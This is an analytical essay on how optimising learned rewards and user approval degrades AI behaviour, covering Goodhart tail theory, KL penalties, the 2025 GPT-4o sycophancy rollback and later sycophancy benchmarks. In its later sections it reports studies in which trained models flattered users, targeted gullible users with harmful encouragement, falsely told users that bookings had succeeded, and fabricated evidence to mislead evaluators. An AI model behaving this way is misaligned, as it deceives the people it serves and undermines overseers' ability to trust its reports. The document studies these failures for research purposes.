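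The gold score rose at first and then fell. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) take this as evidence for the usual reason to use a KL penalty, that a policy close to its starting point stays where the reward model is accurate. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards replies that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial marks of quality come to dominate the score.

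The "true" reward in this experiment was itself a model, so its mistakes, including any tendency to reward flattery, counted as correct. The result shows that a policy trained on an imitation of a judge can end up doing worse by that judge's own standard. It doesn't show how far human opinion of the replies would have fallen, or at what point. The experiment is also several years old, and its particular curves describe the models of that time.

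Theorists have since tried to explain why some proxies fail when strongly optimised and others don't. Much of this work concerns how often a proxy makes very large errors.

### Extreme scores and where they come from

El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as

$$M = G + \xi$$

where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the error. This is the same split as Hibbard's machine receiving people's true satisfaction plus its recogniser's mistake. Imagine a large pool of candidates, which might be replies or whole trained systems, and keep only the fraction $\alpha$ with the highest $M$. A smaller $\alpha$ means stronger optimisation. They first assume that the error is independent of the goal, so that good and bad candidates are equally likely to be overrated.

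A candidate can get a very high score by being very good or by having a very large error. Which is more common depends on how quickly extreme values of quality and error become rare. If the probability of exceeding $x$ is $e^{-x}$ (an exponential tail), doubling $x$ squares that probability, so one in a thousand becomes one in a million. If the probability is proportional to $1/x^3$ (a power-law tail), doubling $x$ only divides it by eight. When error has a power-law tail and quality has an exponential one, nearly all the highest scores will come from large errors.

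Suppose first that goal and error both follow normal distributions, which have light tails. Then optimisation keeps working. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, show that the average goal among the selected candidates grows in proportion to the threshold $m$ that they have to pass. With independent errors,

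$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \sim \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\, m$$

If the goal's variance is four times the error's, each extra point on the measure comes with about 0.8 of a point more of the goal. The goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the measure among the selected candidates fades to zero, so this is called "benign" Goodhart.

If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential tail, the average goal rises with the threshold and then levels off. Past that point, every candidate needs a positive error to pass, and the expected amount by which an exponential error exceeds a given level is the same for every level. A higher score therefore gives no further information about the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this "weak" Goodhart.

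If the error has a power-law tail instead, the average goal value rises and then falls as the selection threshold increases. When a power-law error exceeds some level, the excess tends to be proportional to that level. Poor candidates need larger errors to pass the threshold, so the ones that pass tend to overshoot it by more. Among the selected candidates, the worst therefore have the highest scores on average, which makes the correlation between score and goal negative. This effect is called "strong" Goodhart.

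Optimising a measure whose error follows a power law can still help if the goal has an even heavier tail. The highest scores then belong to candidates that really are exceptional, and the correlation between score and goal approaches one at the top.

The correlation between a measure and the goal is a poor guide to when selecting on the measure will do harm. With heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selection can become counter-productive once the fraction kept is smaller than $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation across the whole pool. At a correlation of 0.99, this would mean keeping at least the top 14%. With normal errors and the same correlation, they estimate that selection can go down to roughly one candidate in 50 billion before the correlation weakens much. Their limit for heavy tails is a rule of thumb. In one of their examples, where the goal also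 has a power-law tail but a lighter one than the error, the damage starts only at about one in four million.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty need not solve the problem if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. There are then policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, but no more true value than the original model.

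A policy can raise its average reward while staying close to the starting model by occasionally giving extremely overrated replies. Suppose the starting model gives a reply overrated by more than 10,000 once in 100 million times, as it would with a tail of $1/x^2$. If the policy does so once in a thousand times instead, the average reward rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01 because the policy is unchanged in the other 999 cases. With even larger, rarer errors, the same gain in reward requires a smaller KL divergence.

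The result is the opposite when errors are light-tailed and independent. If true value has no upper bound, weakening the penalty lets it rise without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token strings and, for the larger model, 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal in most of the tests, with some ambiguity when the larger model scored random strings. They also searched for strings with extreme rewards. The best ones were so improbable that a policy using them 1% of the time would have moved more than 13 nats (the natural unit of KL divergence) for a gain of a few hundredths of a point.

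This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about errors, because nobody knows the true values to compare the scores with. The reward models are also small by current standards, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. Developers can rule out this failure by capping the reward, and a thumbs-up coded as 1 or 0 is already capped.

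### When bad replies are the overrated ones

A cap would not have helped in the worked example. Every number there already lies between 0 and 1, so there are no long tails, yet strong optimisation still leaves the assistant worse than it was before training.

This is because the errors there depend on quality. The error, reward minus quality, is −0.28 for the criticism, −0.12 for the bland reply and +0.24 for the praise, so it rises as the replies get worse.

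If good and bad candidates are equally likely to have any given error, selecting on the measure can waste effort but cannot make the selected group worse on average than the whole pool. A better candidate needs less help from error to pass the threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass. Even in the strong Goodhart case with a bounded goal, where average quality falls from its peak, it falls back towards the pool's average and not below it. The same holds for the exact solution to KL-penalised training with independent errors, whenever that solution exists, because the errors then multiply the weight of every quality level by the same amount.

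So the tails largely determine whether further optimisation keeps helping, but it does worse than not optimising at all only if the measure overrates bad candidates more than good ones, or with more extreme errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, so the measure looks equally reliable for all candidates. But the error has a slightly heavier tail for worse candidates, and as selection becomes stricter, the average value of the goal among the selected candidates falls without limit.

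Majka and El-Mhamdi study another dependent case, in which large errors tend to come with low values of the goal. The goal falls to its minimum, and at a given threshold it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. This seems to reverse the lesson about heavy tails, but part of the effect comes from measuring pressure by the threshold, since fewer candidates pass it when the tail is lighter. If we compare equal fractions instead, the dependence still lowers the goal, but the shape of the tail makes little difference. The average goal is roughly the fraction kept, so keeping the top 1% gives an average of about 0.01, against 1 for the whole pool.

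The errors in approval signals seem likely to depend on quality in this way. Praise for a founder's sound plan can be accurate, so a thumbs-up for it involves little error. The same praise for a flawed plan may please the founder just as much, so the thumbs-up overstates that plan's quality by more. Kwa and colleagues say that independence between error and quality seems to fail in practice, though they don't measure by how much. Other errors, such as a user hitting the wrong button, probably have little to do with quality, and a proxy with mostly errors of that sort would hold up much better under optimisation.

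Dependence can also arise because a system changes the people who rate it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose items are numbers. After each item, a user reports wanting a higher or lower number, but what the user wants drifts towards what they have already seen. The designers' measure accurately reflects the user's original taste but underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best version had a true score of 56,539. They present this as a suggestive toy model, not as evidence about any real platform.

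Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude from these results, in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, that strong Goodhart is the plausible default for a general-purpose system meant to satisfy complicated human preferences. The reward leaves many directions unconstrained, and the error can grow in any of them. They argue for a limit on optimisation, and say that nobody can locate the point where optimisation starts to do harm in advance, because that would require a formula for the true goal.

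Their claim about the breaking point is convincing. The peak at $\beta = 0.035$ was easy to find only because the example stipulates the true quality of every reply. Their claim about the default is weaker. Errors can grow in many directions, but we can't infer from this how heavy their tails are, and the few measurements by Kwa and colleagues suggest the tails are light. Dependence between error and quality seems too likely in approval data to dismiss, but the harm it does at a given optimisation pressure has to be measured case by case.

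### The catastrophe theorem

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing almost any fixed objective of a certain kind will cause a catastrophe.

Their model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer's true reward $r^{*}$ gives every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent has only a proxy $\hat r$. It knows the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected $\hat r$. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they depend on the outcome and not on the actions that led to it.

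Catastrophe gets a precise meaning from two baselines.

- The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the best expected result from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there. It is useless but harmless, so the world stays about as good as it was.

- The primordial value, $\overline V$, is the best expected result from letting the capable agent maximise a reward chosen without any such information. A superintelligent robot with a random reward might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise.

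Marklund and colleagues focus on situations where $\overline V$ is near zero and $V_0$ is well above it. They set a threshold between the two and call any performance below it catastrophic. This explains their remark that the danger comes from competence, since an agent that acts at random lacks the skill to do anything very bad.

Preventing the catastrophe takes information. They measure how much the proxy reveals about the true reward by the mutual information $\mathbb{I}(r^{*};\hat r)$, in bits, and conclude that a safe proxy would need an impractically large amount. A simpler bound gives the idea. Suppose an agent maximising a reward chosen without information has at most one chance in $2^n$ of producing an acceptable outcome. A message of $k$ bits can select among at most $2^k$ proxies, so it can raise that chance to at most

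$$2^{k} \times 2^{-n} = 2^{k-n}$$

If $n$ is a million, the designer must convey nearly a million bits before a good outcome becomes likely, and each comparison between two replies conveys at most one bit.

They also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. They call this Goldilocks' law. An agent with too little capability achieves nothing, while one with too much finds the outcomes that the proxy wrongly ranks highest. The curve in the worked example also peaks in the middle, but the penalty weight $\beta$ limits how far training moves a policy, whereas Goldilocks' law is about limiting what the agent can do.

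### Do the assumptions fit systems trained on approval?

Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that comes from current industrial methods, including RLHF. Their proxy can be a reward model fitted to people's choices between partial sequences of observations, so this part of their set-up matches RLHF. Their other assumptions fit some approval-trained systems much better than others.

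When an assistant's training episode ends with a single reply and the reward model scores only the text, the "outcome" is the text itself. A randomly initialised language model produces gibberish, and a capable system that maximised a random reward over texts would probably do the same. The two baselines would be about equally low, leaving no gap between them for a catastrophe in the paper's sense. A reply can still do harm once someone reads it, as lavish praise for the founder might, but scoring the text alone does not reward the policy for seeking large effects on the world.

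The theorem also assumes an agent that actually maximises its proxy. Training doesn't produce one, for reasons Maier and colleagues explain in the first half of their paper. A model has limited capacity, learns from limited data, and stops short of the best solution. A KL penalty further limits how far it optimises the proxy, and the model may have learned habits instead of a goal. Maier and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because a system that departs from its objective in unknown ways may still pursue something its developers never intended. But a theorem about perfect maximisers can't be used to predict how an ordinary chatbot will behave.

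The model also assumes that the proxy is fixed in advance and that, once we know the true reward, the proxy provides no further information about the environment. But real approval data come from the environment. Meta's hearts, for instance, record how users react in actual conversations. Developers also change the reward when they notice trouble, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o. Revision helps only if someone notices the problem in time and can still undo it, and both might be impossible in a catastrophe.

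The amount of information the proxy has about $r^{*}$ is harder to judge. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from an enormous body of human writing, much of it about what people want and dislike. Under the theorem, whatever the proxy takes from that writing counts towards its information about $r^{*}$, so the total may be much larger than the comparisons alone suggest. Whether it is enough depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are among those a capable agent could reach, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

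The fit becomes closer as a system gains more means of acting and its reward covers a longer period. Suppose the founder's assistant ran the company's accounts, wrote to its investors, and was rewarded according to how satisfied the founder was a year later. Its reward would then depend on outcomes in the world, many unlike anything in its training data. A more capable version would find more ways to produce satisfaction, and the reward model would have to rank all of them correctly near the top.

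## Why does training on users' approval produce flattery?

Optimising approval does harm when people overrate bad replies more than good ones, as they would if they liked being agreed with. Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating users more than the facts or their conduct warrant. Training on approval can increase it if people sometimes prefer agreement to correction, because the reward model then learns to score agreement higher and the policy learns to agree more often. The mathematics of this process is fairly clear, but how much people prefer agreement depends on who is judging and what the agreement is about.

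### From people's choices to a reward

Suppose the founder believes the flawed business plan is sound. Some possible replies endorse that belief and others correct it. A rater who compares two endorsements teaches the reward model nothing about whether endorsing is good. Only a mixed pair, with one agreeing reply and one correcting reply, can do that. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* therefore measures the raters' bias on a prompt $x$ by the average log-odds that they choose the agreeing reply:

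$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \text{ preferred to } y_1 \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is an agreeing reply and $y_0$ a correcting one, both typical of the reference policy. If raters' choices fit the logistic formula used to train reward models, and there is enough data, the learned reward is higher on average for agreeing replies than for correcting ones exactly when $B(x)$ is positive.

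A reward model can score agreement lower than correction on average even when raters choose agreement more often than not. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing reply in about 54% of comparisons with a correction. But the log-odds of winning are +0.41 for the plausible replies and −4.6 for the absurd ones, which gives a weighted average of about −0.1, so the reward model scores agreement slightly lower on average.

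Raters might favour agreement because they share the user's mistaken belief, or because agreeing seems kinder even when they don't. The paper conjectures that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, since that person is most likely to hold the belief. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings and Meta's heart reactions both come from the person who wrote the prompt, whereas the InstructGPT contractors mostly rated replies to other people's prompts.

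### From a reward to a policy

The paper's first theorem gives the exact effect of optimising a fixed reward. Let $g(x,y)$ be any bounded measure of a behaviour. With $\beta$ again as the penalty weight, the change on a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

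Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the replies the model gave before training, the behaviour goes together with a high value of $e^{r/\beta}$. For sycophancy, let $g$ be 1 if a reply endorses a false belief and 0 if it doesn't. If the model endorsed the belief with probability $p$ before training, the change becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing replies and $m_0$ its average over the rest.

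We can check the formula against the earlier example with three replies. Only the lavish praise endorses the founder's belief, and it starts with a probability of 2%. At $\beta = 0.1$, $m_1$ is about 602 and $m_0$ about 307, so the formula gives an increase of 1.8 percentage points, which matches the rise to about 4% in that example's table.

Theorem 2 covers weak optimisation. Like the earlier rule for quality, it needs only the covariance with the reward itself. If

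$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(g, r)\big] > 0$$

then there is some $\beta_0$ such that training with any penalty weight of at least $\beta_0$ increases the behaviour on average across prompts. On a single prompt, this means that sycophancy starts to rise if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. The praise scores 0.64 and the other two replies average 0.55, so it gains from the start.

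Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages because they dominate the exponential. If the careful criticism scored 0.65 instead of 0.62, weak optimisation would still favour praise, since the bland reply lowers the average of the alternatives, but strong optimisation would favour the criticism. Conversely, weak optimisation can reduce flattery at first, and stronger optimisation can then increase it if a few flattering replies score very high.

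The researchers tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. A model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt, and three open reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters scored them. On about 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The size of the reward model made little difference. The instructions used to produce the two sets may also have changed their tone, so some of the gap could come from higher scores for an encouraging style.

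The researchers then tried best-of-n sampling with a different model. Choosing from more samples made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and rarer on the others, which were the majority in these tests. This supports the theory's account of which way optimisation shifts sycophancy. It also shows that optimising a reward learned from human preferences can make a model less sycophantic.

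The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda^{*}(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example this is about 0.067, which returns praise to its original 2%. Of the policies that don't increase agreement, the resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary training would produce. The researchers proved this but did not train a model with the correction. The correction doesn't remove any sycophancy the model already had, and it needs a detector that can identify endorsement of a false belief. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

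### How much do people prefer agreement?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, looked for the bias in the preference data itself. They used a language model to grade how much each reply in three public datasets of human choices validated the user, and whether the user's claim deserved validation. In checks, the grader agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time.

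| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred reply more validating | Equal | Less validating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers asked to judge as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website, judging replies to their own prompts | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People preferred validating replies only slightly, and often where validation was right. When the user made a valid factual claim, the preferred reply was more validating than the other by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. A reward model should learn to favour validation in such cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple account that annotators generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them.

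When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as an unfair complaint about a friend, raters preferred validation by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, they preferred pushback by 2.3 points. We would expect this pattern if people are most biased when judging replies to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions to raters, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

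A small preference for validation can have a large effect under strong optimisation. In HH-RLHF, the more validating reply won about 59% of the time, excluding ties, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35. If validation were the only difference between two replies, training at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of the more validating one by about 35. The same calculation for Community Alignment gives 2.7. These figures are only illustrative, because real replies differ in many other ways and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these data.

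### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It published a fuller account on 2 May.

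OpenAI says it trains models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. It believes that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes in the April update, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen without any signal changing its verdict. Suppose the primary signal scores honest criticism 0.3 above praise, while the thumbs signal scores praise 0.5 above criticism. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the combined reward favours criticism by

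$$0.3(1-w) - 0.5w = 0.3 - 0.8w$$

At a weight of 0.1 the criticism wins comfortably. Above 0.375 the praise wins. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and in an A/B test, which compares versions of a model on a small share of users, people seemed to like the new one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. No test before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

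The A/B test was poorly suited to revealing the problem because it measured users' approval and use of the model, and training had just rewarded the model for winning that approval. If people like flattery, a flattering model will do well in such a test.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It has since changed how it reviews models before release.

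OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. No published experiment separates their effects, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The incident is stronger evidence that favourable user ratings can hide sycophancy than that training on ratings caused it.

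OpenAI also says that the thumbs signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This is plausible, since a user knows whether the code ran and whether the reply answered the question they meant to ask, which a hired rater may not. Discarding these ratings would remove information about failures along with the bias towards agreement.

### Learning whom to flatter

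Two experiments from 2024 tested what models learn when their raters can be misled or won over. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards the highly rated replies and away from the poorly rated ones.

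Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy-like conversations, simulated users who wanted to do things like take drugs or steal gave good ratings to encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed, users tended to give bad ratings if the model told them about the error. They couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. On political questions, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

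In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, and these users' background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave suitable advice to nearly everyone else. It could still learn to target them when their descriptions did not call them gullible.

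The RLHF objective rewards the best reply to each prompt separately, so the majority's good judgement doesn't protect the minority. If the prompt shows what kind of user is speaking, the highest-scoring policy gives honest advice to users who reward honesty and encouragement to those who reward that instead. The minority only has to be large enough for training to pick up the pattern. An average across all users may also look fine, since 98% of them are getting good advice.

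Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the trained models' behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved scores on those tests but did little to reduce the behaviour in the therapy conversations. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better. In the booking task, this stopped the false claims but left the model discouraging users from booking, which was harder to notice.

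Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected the chatbot to behave badly and designed users who would reward it for doing so. Their results show what optimisation can do with such users but don't measure how common those users are. In one setting, users acted on harmful advice, enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

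Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used real people as evaluators. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks with ordinary RLHF methods. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. For the questions, they tried a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and another fitted to human judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

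Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten computing students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgments. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs, counting only tasks the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
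|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward fitted to similar judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so the higher approval came mostly from more persuasive mistakes. The trained models made up more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness instead, the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

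This failure differs from flattery because the evaluators had no opinion for the models to agree with. They wanted the right answer and had a financial incentive to find it. But training rewarded answers that looked right, and people with limited time couldn't always tell whether they were. This violates the second condition for safe optimisation, since the models gained approval by deceiving the people who gave it, even though nobody had trained them to deceive. The models were small and are now old, and experts with more time would presumably catch more errors.

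### What comes from other stages of training

Sycophancy may also have sources other than training on approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, from before any fine-tuning to final release. The study used multiple-choice questions to measure both how strongly a model preferred its answer and whether it changed that answer.

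A user's claim can influence a model without changing its answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer odds of 20 to 1 over a wrong one, a lead of about 3 in log-odds, and the user's claim lowers that lead by 2. The model keeps its answer, but one that started at 5 to 1, a lead of about 1.6, would switch after the same shift. Counting only changed answers would make the first model look less influenced by the user, when it was just more confident to begin with.

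With this method, Yao and colleagues found two kinds of sycophancy: deferring to claims in a prompt and giving in to a user's objection. Models already deferred to claims before fine-tuning, and gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable person's. But they mostly kept their answers when a user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." After fine-tuning, every version gave in to this objection more often than the original model did, however certain the model had been of its answer. If the objection named another answer, most fine-tuned models gave up firmly held answers about as often as doubtful ones, which looks more like obedience than a response to evidence.

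Learning from approval can't fully explain flattery, because models defer to users' claims before anyone has rated a reply. It better explains why models give in when users object, but fine-tuning also includes imitating example replies, and earlier studies disagree about which stage is responsible.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge may not remove the bias either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that might lead an AI judge to favour sycophantic replies, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They had a model write marking instructions for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony were to reward replies that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

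They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each set of judge instructions, and again with instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, averaged over all 20 values, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the judge favoured the value and 36.9% when it favoured the opposite. This average gap had grown from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3 points after 1,000. The largest gap was 6 points, for supportiveness. These values were chosen to produce an effect. Among 20 values picked at random, favouring the value increased inappropriate agreement for some and reduced it for others.

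A model can also become more sycophantic without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question, which raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. OpenAI reported that stored memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

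### Sycophancy in current models

Models released in 2026 still flatter users who pressure them. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) tested eight of them in conversations where a simulated user insisted, pleaded or mentioned personal experience over five messages. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review wanted help to justify manipulating test data. A separate model judged whether the assistant had made unjustified concessions and whether it had responded properly to the user's feelings.

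With ordinary instructions, the share of conversations containing sycophancy ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra was near the low end, at 27.4%. About a third of the failures were serious. Of all the failures, 94% came after the assistant's first reply, so a test with only one question would have missed most of them. The most common failure was to abandon a well-supported position when the user insisted without giving new evidence.

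These results are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a typical user meets flattery. Pulipaka and colleagues had the simulated users keep up the pressure, which made the conversations somewhat less realistic. They also wrote two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had already failed. DeepSeek was one of the eight models tested, so this selection may have raised its failure rate relative to the others.

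Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra, so they could evidently give more honest answers than they did by default. But they also became colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to respond properly to users' feelings in 41.8% of the conversations testing this, up from 5.5%. Instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided this problem in the four models tested and still cut sycophancy by about half or more, though the researchers had tuned those instructions to their own test.

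Models also differ in how they respond to users' distress. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) compared six commercial models' responses to users about to make premature decisions. Only Claude Opus treated emotional vulnerability as a reason for more caution. When one exhausted user just wanted it to confirm a choice, it declined and asked whether the user was drawn to the new situation or only wanted to escape the old one.

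## Do people approve of what is good for them?

Flattery would do little damage if people enjoyed it and then made up their own minds. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested whether they do. The researchers studied advice about personal matters, where there is often no fact to check a reply against. An AI can flatter users here by affirming what they did. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts the statement but pleases the person.

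### How often AI models take the user's side

The researchers first gave three sets of messages to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The newest was GPT-5, so the results are for models that are now at least a year old.

- The first set was 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with an answer from a forum user or a professional columnist.
- The second was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were at fault. The researchers chose only posts where the verdict went against the author.
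- The third was 6,560 statements about possibly harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

For the advice requests and the harmful actions, another AI model sorted the replies by whether they explicitly endorsed the user's action, explicitly did not, or took no clear side. The endorsement rate is the share of endorsements among the replies that took a side. On the advice requests, it was 39% for the human advisers and averaged about 87% for the models. The models also sided with 51% of the forum authors whom readers had found at fault, and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

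The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", is probably a difference in percentage points. The paper does not explain how it was calculated, but 49 is the average of 48, 51 and 47, the figures for the three sets of messages. The caption to the results describes the 48, which is for advice requests, as a difference from the human baseline of 39%. The models therefore endorsed users on about 87% of those requests, more than twice as often as people did. An ordinary 49% increase would put them at only about 58%. The 47, which is for harmful actions, is not really a gap, because that set had no human answers to compare.

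Most replies to the advice requests took no side, and the endorsement rate leaves them out. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives counts that can be used to compare all replies. The models explicitly endorsed the user in about 25% of their replies, and people did so in about 12%. The difference in explicit disapproval was larger, at 3% for the models and 19% for people.

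The forum result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human figure is 0% by design and random guessing would also have sided with about half the posters. The 51% rate could therefore come from either poor moral judgement or a tendency to please.

### What agreement does to people's judgement

Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then measured the effects of such replies. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum. In one, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas in the home of a sister-in-law who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. Participants read a reply saying either that he had done nothing wrong or that he had been inconsiderate. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded friendly or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed that a person or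 an AI had written it.

In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Both versions had to be polite and empathic.

The table shows regression estimates of how much higher or lower the answers were after the approving reply than after the disapproving one. The scales run up to 7.

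| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair | Rated quality | Moral trust | Wish to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.61 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat (800) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.45 | +0.61 |

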